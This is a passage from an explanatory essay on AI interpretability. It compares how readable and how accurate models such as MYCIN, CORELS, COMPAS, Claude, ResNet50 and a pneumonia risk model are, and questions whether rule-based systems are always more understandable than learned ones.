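The explanation adds no information beyond the facts and the prediction, so it can help only people who haven't made full use of those, which is nearly everyone. The ideal decision-maker in the proof also knows how the facts and predictions relate to the true outcomes, including where the model tends to fail. Real doctors don't know this, but an explanation can give them reason to suspect where the model fails. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating how much a decision could improve at best, then measuring how much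 it does improve when people receive the explanation.

### Are rules understandable and learned models not?

MYCIN and Claude fit the OECD's contrast between rule-based systems and neural networks well, but the ten cases as a whole fit it less closely. A doctor could read MYCIN's rule 36 in a few seconds, while Anthropic's researchers needed several tools to recover part of how Claude adds two numbers.

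Most of the other cases don't fit the pattern of readable hand-written rules and opaque learned models. People can read the CORELS list and the pneumonia curves, though both came from data. Researchers also recovered most of the algorithm in the modular addition network, even though no human wrote it. Experts designed COMPAS, but defendants can't read it because the company keeps the formula secret. The best-fitting choice programs were explicit code, and even specialists struggled with the longer ones. Othello-GPT also seems to contain if-then rules, but far too many to follow easily.

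A model's size and vocabulary are therefore better guides to its readability than its origin. Rules written by people do have the advantage that someone can ask the author why a rule is there, although experts often struggle to answer. By contrast, the only explanation in the records for why CORELS singled out men aged 18 to 20 is that doing so reduced the error.

### Does readability always cost accuracy?

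Models can be simple or transparent without losing much accuracy. The three-rule list and the pneumonia model both performed about as well as opaque models. In the apartment experiments, the two-fact model was about as accurate as the eight-fact one.

Among neural networks, the more capable model can be easier or harder to understand. ResNet50 classifies 76% of test photographs correctly and VGG16 72%, and people recognised ResNet50's patterns more reliably in Colin and colleagues' experiment. ResNet50's single neurons were no easier to recognise than VGG16's, however, so the result depends on how researchers divide up the network. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), people tried to predict where a feature would respond in a new image. They did consistently worse with features from large general-purpose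 networks than with features from networks that had learned from labelled images.

Readable models can also perform worse, as additive models do on most tables and the discovered programs do at predicting human choices. For language, nobody has built a readable model that comes close to Claude, and the sparse networks that need more parameters or computation to be readable are still small.

The usual measure of accuracy can also favour the wrong model, such as one with an uncorrected asthma term or an orbit network that just continues the curve. In both cases, the extra accuracy came from a pattern that holds only while conditions stay the same. For the asthma model, conditions would change if the hospital started sending asthma patients home.
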